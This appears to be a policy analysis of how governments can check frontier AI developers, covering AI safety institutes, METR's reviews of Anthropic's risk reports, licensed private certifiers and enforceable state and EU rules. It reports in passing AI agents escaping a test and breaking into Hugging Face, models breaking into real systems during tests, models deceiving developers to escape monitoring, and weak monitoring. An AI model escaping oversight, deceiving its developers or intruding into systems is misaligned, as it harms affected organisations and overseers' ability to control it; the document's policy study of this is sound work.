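CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce secretary, and several bills would give it a firmer legal basis. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would establish a centre within NIST to develop voluntary best practices and to assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information".

In June the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363. The bill would establish the Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI) within 60 days of becoming law (House Science Committee, 2026). Obernolte proposed raising the center's funding from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. FedScoop reports that he couldn't yet say exactly how much CAISI would need, while Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.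 The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would go further by authorising $100 million, moving the centre out of NIST and having it license private auditors of AI models. Disagreement over how far the draft should override state laws has left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

Conservative supporters such as the America First Policy Institute also want Congress to authorise CAISI by statute so that its work is protected from political turnover. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and might reassure recruits who wonder whether their jobs will exist in two years. However, it probably wouldn't have saved Burns or made the White House read CAISI's test results. Transformer reads Obernolte's bill as mostly letting the centre continue its current work, with more stability and a little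 more money.

### CAISI since the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This is presumably why CAISI is now called CAISSI in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work seems largely unchanged. It is industry's main contact in government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

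A new task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, rather than CAISI, handles the Accord. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That body would overlap heavily with CAISI's work on standards. NIST's description of CAISI doesn't mention the Accord, though the task force could still ask CAISI for technical help.

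In the meantime the centre writes guidance. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives to someone attempting a harmful task. Such guidance is voluntary, but it may matter in court. California has to show what a competent developer would have done before the Hugging Face break-in. It can't use guidance that came out afterwards to prove what OpenAI should have known in July, but a state that sues over the next incident could cite it.

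### Smaller institutes

Most other institutes are much smaller than AISI, and none of those below can fine a developer. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The institute mainly funds and conducts research. Japan's institute, founded the same year, started with a few dozen people and concentrates on guidance. For example, it has advised organisations that use AI on how to prepare for incidents. This advice is more useful to a hospital or a bank than to someone investigating a developer.

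France's institute, INESIA, founded in 2025, instead coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It has no separate legal identity. This arrangement costs little and avoids competition for the same few engineers, but each member also has other work to do. Another member, PEReN, lends data scientists to French regulators that can't hire enough of their own, so France already has a small version of a shared technical team.

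### Should testers also enforce the rules?

People who favour the institute model argue that companies share more with testers who can't punish them. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards and explains how its filters work is showing testers where to attack. If every weakness could become evidence for a fine, company lawyers would want to attend each meeting, and engineers would volunteer much less. Institutes may also find it easier to recruit, since many researchers would rather study models than spend years on a court case.

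The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. Intelligence agencies might be less willing to supply this information if a company's lawyers could later ask to see how officials designed a test.

Critics reply that when access is by invitation, the company decides how much to give. IFP notes that the US cybersecurity agency, whose job is to protect critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. The developer with the most to hide also has the most reason to refuse access. An institute with no legal powers also depends on its own government's goodwill, which CAISI lost within a few months.

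AISI's record shows that testers can get good access without the threat of a fine, but not that such a threat would make access worse. AISI says it expanded its work with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in 2025. These companies had reasons to agree that had little to do with AISI's lack of powers, such as expert testing and better relations with a government. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also mentions public trust. The European Commission can now compel developers to grant access. If its testers find much less than AISI does in the same models, the case for separating testing from enforcement will be stronger.

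The argument that enforcement powers make it harder to recruit is weaker. The EU's AI Office has such powers and has struggled to hire, but its pay scale and citizenship rule explain that well enough.

The power to investigate can be separated from the power to punish, though both sides of the debate tend to treat them as one. In American air accident investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel airlines and manufacturers to produce evidence, but it can't fine them or ground an aircraft. Its conclusions about the cause of a crash aren't admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. An AI institute could likewise have a legal right to test any frontier model, while a separate regulator decided on penalties. The institute would then no longer depend on companies' invitations, and it would keep much of their trust. This arrangement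 seems better than either a purely voluntary institute or a regulator that does everything itself, though a hostile government could still appoint a weak director or cut the institute's budget.

### Getting findings to a regulator

A separate institute helps enforcement only if its findings reach someone who can act on them. The UK has no regulator of frontier models, so AISI has no one in the country to refer the hypothetical developer to.

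Suppose a regulator relies on an institute for all its testing, and each of the six steps leading to a penalty has a 90% chance of success. If the institute reports every breach it finds, the chance of a penalty is 53%. If it reports only one in ten, the chance is about 5%. The expected fine is then €16 million, less than the €20 million the hypothetical developer gains by lying. The institute would have to report more than about one breach in eight to deter the developer.

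The institute therefore doesn't have to report everything, and could compromise by treating weak safeguards the way security researchers treat software flaws. Those researchers usually tell the software's maker first and go public only after giving it time to fix the flaw. The institute could likewise tell the developer first, and refer the case to the regulator if the developer did nothing for, say, 30 days. If a developer makes false statements to the authorities, the institute should tell the regulator at once, because the developer shouldn't be able to escape punishment for a lie by correcting it once someone has noticed.

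The regulator also needs a reason to respond. In American aviation, the transport secretary must answer the safety board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any of them. A similar duty would have forced the White House to explain publicly why it disagreed with CAISI, at least where the findings weren't secret, though it wouldn't have required anyone to agree.

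The regulator will probably have to commission a new test for a case that may end in court. An institute's agreement with a developer may restrict how the institute can use its results, and the developer's lawyers would ask whether years of friendly cooperation had affected the institute's judgement. The European Commission already has to consider such links when it appoints outside experts. An institute could keep a few testers out of its voluntary work so that they could act as independent experts, although a team of 40 would struggle to spare them.

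Governments can also act on a finding as customers. CAISI has an agreement with the agency that manages much federal purchasing to support evaluations when the government buys AI. An official can decline to buy a model based on a test result they trust, without proving that anyone broke the law. A developer that earns little from government contracts could ignore this, but the largest developers compete hard for those contracts.

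## Can outside auditors and the companies themselves supply the missing expertise?

Many of the people who can test frontier models well work for the companies that build them or for a few small organisations that examine them. A government that can't hire these people might still be able to use their work. It can require developers to test their own models and report the results, rely on auditors whom the developers engage, or license private bodies to certify that developers meet a standard. Each arrangement moves work out of government, but officials still have some checking to do.

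| | Company reports on itself | Company engages an auditor | State licenses certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company, though donors fund METR | The company |
| Who chooses the auditor | There is no auditor | The company | The company, from a licensed list |
| Access | Everything the company has | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the certifier's standards require |
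| Who sees the findings | The company, and others as far as it chooses or the law requires | The company, then the public after any redactions | The certifier, and the licensing body if it investigates |
| What the state must still check | Whether the report is true and complete | Whether the auditor was independent and saw enough | Whether the certifier is competent and strict |

### What companies disclose about themselves

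Companies do sometimes publish bad news. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, along with a review of that case by its own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. If Anthropic had kept quiet, a regulator without access to its systems would have had little chance of finding out.

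A company can also miss problems it is honestly looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The search relied on an AI agent and overlooked some tests that had internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Those tests contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

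Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, not METR, but it might not have done so without having to prepare files for an outsider. A regulator can create the same pressure by requesting information, which takes few engineers. This works less well on a company that wants to deceive, such as the invented developer, which already knew about the 55% and left it out.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

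In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. It worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

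Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited ability to cause such harm, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

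The most important thing for an official to know is why the risk is low. If it is low because safeguards work, the next model may be safe too, but if it is low because the models are limited, the conclusion no longer applies when a more capable model arrives. The review appeared 97 days after the last date that Anthropic's report covered, a long time in this industry.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator relying on the published report would probably have rated it too highly. The EU's AI Office can demand the full version, but California's attorney general would need a subpoena or a court order if Anthropic refused.

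METR's access has varied with what Anthropic agreed to each time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, more than METR had for the October 2026 review. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to improve its reasoning, at least when the company is willing.

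The terms changed again in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, after seeing extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research in the same report METR reviewed. A developer has a good deal of freedom, even with an honest auditor, if it writes its own threshold, decides whether its models have crossed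 it and can revise it later.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Redactions had been a smaller problem with the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

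Deeper access therefore left the public more dependent on METR's judgement. A law could reduce this dependence by requiring the auditor to give the regulator a full copy in confidence. The regulator might need two or three good engineers to understand it, instead of a whole testing team.

### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations, but Anthropic also pays a commercial evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

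Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's managers might hesitate to publish a finding that hurts a product their engineers use every day. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run its evaluation business may not see it that way. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

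In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that even METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that accountants with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

He wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR has since criticised the company's evidence twice, which is some evidence of independence. But METR also agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells a developer that a model is too dangerous to use. Gyges's point about authority still stands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR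 can only report a problem and hope that someone acts.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends the hired-auditor model to more companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time will spend the first month without the standards they are supposed to apply.

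The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, though it may embarrass itself and annoy the White House. The companies also have less than a month to find their auditors, which favours firms they already know. No agreed rules govern what embedded evaluators may see or must report, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found widespread questions about the field's science and independence. The January standards could answer some of these questions if the government employs people who can tell a demanding standard from an easy one.

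### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a legal basis for private checking in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, license several private regulators and require companies to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete, and companies could switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to produce better methods of regulation, including some that use AI.

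*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapted the idea into a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license technically credible private bodies that are independent of industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

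A developer loses the shield if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, so the invented developer would lose it if someone proved that it had hidden the 55% on purpose. The shield also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. A year before the escape that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people online. He thought OpenAI should probably be liable in that case.

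The case for the scheme rests partly on expertise. A private body can pay market salaries and hire people of any nationality, which the AI Office can't. Ball argued that a specialised body would know more about developers than a government agency could, and that separate bodies could suit separate markets, such as openly available models. He also thought developers might care more about a respected certificate than an ordinary fine, because customers in regulated industries would look for the certificate. Without such a scheme, he warned, judges and juries without particular expertise would write the first real standards in lawsuits.

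Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which removes the legal shield from all its clients at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

Whether certifiers stay honest depends on how many clients they have and how often the commission catches them. Suppose a certifier has *n* clients that are equally profitable. If it is strict with one of them, that client leaves. If it is lenient, it keeps them all unless the commission finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses everything. Writing *q* for the chance of discovery, strictness pays only if

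(n − 1) > (1 − q) × n, or q > 1/n.

With ten clients, a 10% chance of discovery is about enough to deter a certifier from leniency. But if three certifiers share six frontier developers, each has two clients, and the chance must exceed 50%. Competition between certifiers, which Ball wants, therefore makes leniency more tempting when there are so few developers. The model leaves out reputation, lawsuits and clients outside the frontier, all of which should discourage leniency.

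The commission could achieve this with a small team. Suppose each developer has one model certified a year, and the commission retests four of the six models, chosen at random. If its evaluators find a hidden ability nine times in ten and it always revokes the licence, a lenient certifier faces a 60% chance of losing its business. At 48 staff-weeks each, the four tests need between four and five evaluators, compared with 18 in the hypothetical 40-person unit. But if the evaluators find the ability only one time in twenty, the certifier's chance of losing its business is just 5%, even if the commission retests all six models. Licensing can reduce the number of evaluators a state needs, but they must still be very good. They would also have to keep running tests themselves, or they could lose the ability to judge tests run by others, as America's aviation regulator did with Boeing.

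The commission might also be reluctant to revoke a licence, its main sanction. Revoking one of three would strip protection from a third of the frontier developers, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and would keep it for serious misconduct. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they settled a criminal case against the accounting firm KPMG, partly because its collapse would have left only three large audit firms.

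An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to arrange audits. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited polluted less.

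For AI, the state would similarly choose the auditor and collect the fees from all the developers. Developers couldn't leave a strict auditor, so the auditor would gain much less from being lenient. Developers would also lose the freedom to shop around for a cheaper or cleverer regulator, which is central to Hadfield and Clark's idea, but with only six or so developers, that freedom seems worth less than honest reports. However, a model's abilities are much harder to remeasure than chimney emissions, so the repeat tests would again depend on skilled evaluators.

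### How many qualified auditors exist?

All these arrangements draw on a small number of people. METR has about 30 staff, so the six at Anthropic are about a fifth of the organisation. Placing six people at each of the six Accord companies would take 36.

A rough count of evaluators needs some guesswork, because few organisations publish how many of their staff can test a frontier model:

| Organisation | Evaluators | Basis for the estimate |
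|---|---|---|
| METR | 20 | Two-thirds of its staff |
| Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Redwood Research and SecureBio | 40 | A guess of ten at each |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | All its technical staff |
| CAISI | 18 | 45% of about 40 staff, as in the hypothetical unit |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | 16 | 45% of its 36 staff |
| Total | about 190 | |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It leaves out Accenture, which has plenty of AI engineers, though it's unclear how many of them have tested a frontier model. It also leaves out employees of the AI companies, who could do the work but would first have to quit and sell their shares.

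Only about 60 of the evaluators in this count work for private organisations, so a team of six for each Accord company would take more than half of them. The four smaller organisations and METR also have their own research to do. Nvidia mainly makes chips and might manage with a smaller team, but a developer training several models at once might need a larger one.

Funding is growing faster than the supply of qualified people. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, enough to employ about 570 technical staff at $350,000 each, or three times the total in the table. Some of it will presumably go to computing and training. In the short term, though, the companies' money will mostly raise salaries for people who can already do this work.

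This would affect regulators first. An evaluator who moved from the AI Office to METR could do similar work and earn at least 80% more before tax. Staff already move between the AI Office, the UK institute and the AI companies.

Evaluators often work for several sides even without changing employers. METR partners with the UK institute, belongs to California's cybersecurity task force and gives the AI Office technical assistance, while also assessing the companies these bodies watch. This spreads scarce knowledge but makes independent experts harder to find. If 36 of the 60 private evaluators join embedded teams, the European Commission may have only about two dozen to choose from when it appoints outside experts, and some of those will also have worked for developers.

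The supply of experts can grow, because security engineers and biologists can learn to test models. Six people working inside Anthropic will learn things that no regulator could teach them. A licensing law could make that experience available to the regulator by requiring certifiers to lend it staff for part of each year, as long as those staff didn't examine their own clients.

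## Which AI safety rules can a regulator with little expertise enforce?

If only a few hundred people outside the AI companies can test a frontier model, lawmakers have good reason to write rules that need fewer such people. California has done this with SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), and New York with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice requires more judgement from officials. It is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about the most capable models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that part might shape expectations worldwide.

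The table ranks ten duties by the technical judgement it takes to prove a breach, starting with the least.

| Duty | Where | What proves a breach | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with the regulator | New York | No current statement on file | A clerk |
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | A missing or outdated web page | A clerk |
| Name responsible people | New York, EU Code | Filings, board minutes, organisation charts | A lawyer |
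| Keep records | All three | The developer can't produce a required document | A lawyer |
| Leave whistleblowers unpunished | California | Emails, personnel files, the timing of a dismissal | An employment lawyer |
| Report incidents on time | All three | The date of the report and the date staff knew | An investigator, with an engineer to read the logs |
| Accept extra duties above a compute threshold | All three | Chip numbers, running times and bills | An accountant, with an engineer |
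| Make no false statements about risk | California, New York | Test logs and emails that contradict the statement | An investigator, with an engineer |
| Follow its own framework | California, New York | Internal records that contradict the promises | A lawyer or a team of evaluators, depending on the wording |
| Keep risk "acceptable" and safeguards "appropriate" | EU Code | New tests and expert testimony | A team of evaluators |

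### Filings, names and deadlines

From January, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to build or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's offices, its main owners and three people who will answer the regulator's questions. The regulator publishes the names of companies that have filed, so a journalist could spot one that hasn't. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

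New York's named contacts only have to receive inquiries. A developer can satisfy the EU Code by making one executive responsible for monitoring risk and keeping that person out of research and product development. An organisation chart shows whether such an executive exists. To learn whether anyone listens to that executive, an official would have to interview staff and read minutes, which takes persistence but no engineering expertise.

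SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, and a clerk can check that all ten are there. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. But it makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. A regulator needs no expertise to check a promise that two outside teams will test each model for four weeks before release, but even an expert would struggle to check a promise of "appropriate external testing".

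To enforce a reporting deadline, an official has to know when the reporting period began. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. Counting from that day, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August. New York's period can also begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. OpenAI's staff had found on 5 July that agents controlled an internal service, and an engineer would have to judge whether that was enough to support such a belief.

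The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in is not known to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI could argue that neither state would require a report of a similar incident. The EU Code includes cyberattacks, which leaves much less room for dispute.

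### Employees who report their employer

An engineer who helped run the hypothetical developer's tests knows about the 55% figure and can tell an investigator which logs to request. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employment lawyer can argue such a case without understanding the model. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

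Suppose a dozen people know about the 55%, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 46%. If each of the other five steps to a penalty has a 90% chance of succeeding, the developer faces a 27% chance of a fine. Under the EU's maximum fine, lying stops being profitable when that chance reaches about 7%. Even if each person had only a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of a fine would be about 13%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues tend to share the same loyalties and fears.

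Whistleblowers can do much of an inspector's work, but they can reveal only what someone in the company already knows. Their legal protection is also uneven. Californians who don't work on these risks must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU Code mentions freedom from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters warned in 2025 that existing legal protections in Europe were limited, and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

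### Counting training compute

A training-compute threshold lets a regulator apply a number instead of judging how dangerous a model is. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. The main reason for using compute, given in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is that a government can learn the size of a training run in advance but often learns what a model can do only after training or even release.

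Calculating training compute takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that. The total is 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above Europe's threshold but below the American one. If the developer then spends another 60 days on reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) on the same chips, the total rises to 1.04 × 10²⁶. Both state laws then apply, because they count later training of the same model. An accountant with the invoices can do most of this calculation, but needs an engineer to establish which runs went into which model. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

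Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities, partly because models can now gain so much from extra compute after training, as AISI's cyber tests showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below all three thresholds. Under the EU Code, developers should consider the compute a model uses when it runs, but only for models the rules already cover.

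Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), distillation can transfer much of a large model's reasoning ability to a far smaller one. The small model's own training may use little compute, although most of its ability comes from a model whose training used a great deal.

A fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models over time. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be 1/64 of frontier compute three years later. The drafters of the EU Code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its strictest rules, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory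 threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can change the threshold under Article 51 (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu), but it needs experts to choose the new number.

A threshold is still an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, provided officials can add a dangerous model that falls below it. California has also ordered a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

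### Checks built into hardware

Hardware could provide some of this independent verification. Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing, and regulators could use these records now. But the records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split a training run between providers. Software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

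A meter inside each chip would be harder to avoid. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and people with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, which would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. By that estimate, regulators would have to wait until at least 2032 even if chipmakers started today.

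Regulators would then need specialists in chip security to approve the meters and investigate tampering, and those specialists are scarce too. Even a perfect meter would measure only computing, which is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Hardware checks seem more useful for a treaty between countries that distrust each other than for a regulator that can demand invoices from a few known companies.

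### What counts as acceptable risk

The EU Code lets developers release a model only if they judge its systemic risks "acceptable", and requires safeguards that can withstand attack. To prove that a developer misjudged the risks or that its safeguards are too weak, officials may need a full evaluation and experts who can defend the results. A full evaluation took the hypothetical unit 48 staff-weeks.

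New York considered a similar standard in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law instead relies mainly on documents and reports, which makes it much easier to enforce. But a developer can comply with it and still release a model that the earlier version might have kept off the market.

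Lawmakers can make part of a vague standard checkable. The EU Code calls for developers to define measurable tiers of capability and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. Suppose the invented developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of the cyberattack tasks. A lawyer who finds the 55% score in the logs and no extra safeguards in place can prove that the developer broke its own rule. The lawyer doesn't need to know whether half is the right threshold, but someone else has to judge that, because a developer that writes its own tiers can set them too high.

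### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Belfield suggested that AI developers might have to submit one before a large training run, as companies already do to build and operate nuclear power plants. Regulators could later require developers to get approval before training or release.

The EU Code already calls for much of what a safety case contains. A developer must explain why its model's risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin remains and what would make the explanation invalid. But it can sell the model without approval, so officials who find the evidence inconclusive must then show that a product already in use is dangerous. If the law required approval before sale, inconclusive evidence would keep the model off the market. Officials would only have to find a serious gap in the developer's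 argument, which is usually easier than proving danger.

Reviewers of developers' safety cases would still have to recognise gaps in them. Suppose developers submit 12 safety cases a year, two of them for models too dangerous to release. Reviewers who judge nine cases in ten correctly would approve a dangerous model about once every five years and wrongly block about one safe model a year. Reviewers who guessed would, on average, approve one dangerous model and block five safe ones every year.

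METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report just by reading the internal version, which suggests that checking a safety case takes much less work than testing a model. A few reviewers as skilled as METR's might be enough for a small number of developers. Deciding how much proof to demand would be harder, since nobody can yet reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator might set the standard so high that it approves nothing, or so low that it accepts whatever the industry currently does.

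### Leaving the evidence to victims and courts

Liability leaves much of the investigation to the people a model has harmed. Their lawyers can obtain internal documents through the court, question employees under oath and pay expert witnesses. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. But both laws leave older legal rights in place, which is why California could sue OpenAI under public nuisance law. A victim suing for negligence could also use a developer's published framework to show what the developer considered careful.

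This works best for victims with technical staff. Hugging Face had detailed records and engineers who could interpret them, but a patient harmed by an attack on a hospital may never learn which model the attacker used. If a case does reach trial, a judge or jury with no special knowledge still has to choose between rival experts.

Liability also deters less once the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers would have to hire evaluators to set their prices, from the same small pool that regulators draw on.

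### Punishing concealment

The ban on false statements in California and New York is probably the most useful state rule for catching the hypothetical developer. An investigator needs the published 12% figure, the logs that show 55%, and emails proving that managers had seen the higher figure. An engineer has to explain why omitting the 55% figure was misleading, but nobody has to repeat the tests. Both laws exempt false statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

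The penalties are the weak part of these laws. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, well below the €20 million the developer gained by lying. Both states' penalty clauses also cover only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have a duty to tell the truth but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

The ban also does not cover a developer that never tested the model with better tools and so reports the 12% in good faith. Lawmakers therefore need to combine the ban with a duty to test properly, as the EU Code does by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations. It takes an expert to judge whether a developer's tests meet that standard.

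### Does easy enforcement produce only paperwork?

A regulator could enforce every filing duty and still miss a dangerous model. SB 53's basic transparency report includes the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, none of which makes anyone safer. Officials may also spend their time on late filings because those cases are easy to win. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. The features that all uses of a model share, such as its size and training compute, are easy to measure but are often weak indicators of harm. The paper favors regulating particular uses and their effects instead.

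Regulating AI by how it is used makes sense for hiring or lending, where existing regulators understand the harm. It helps less with an agent that escapes during a test, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

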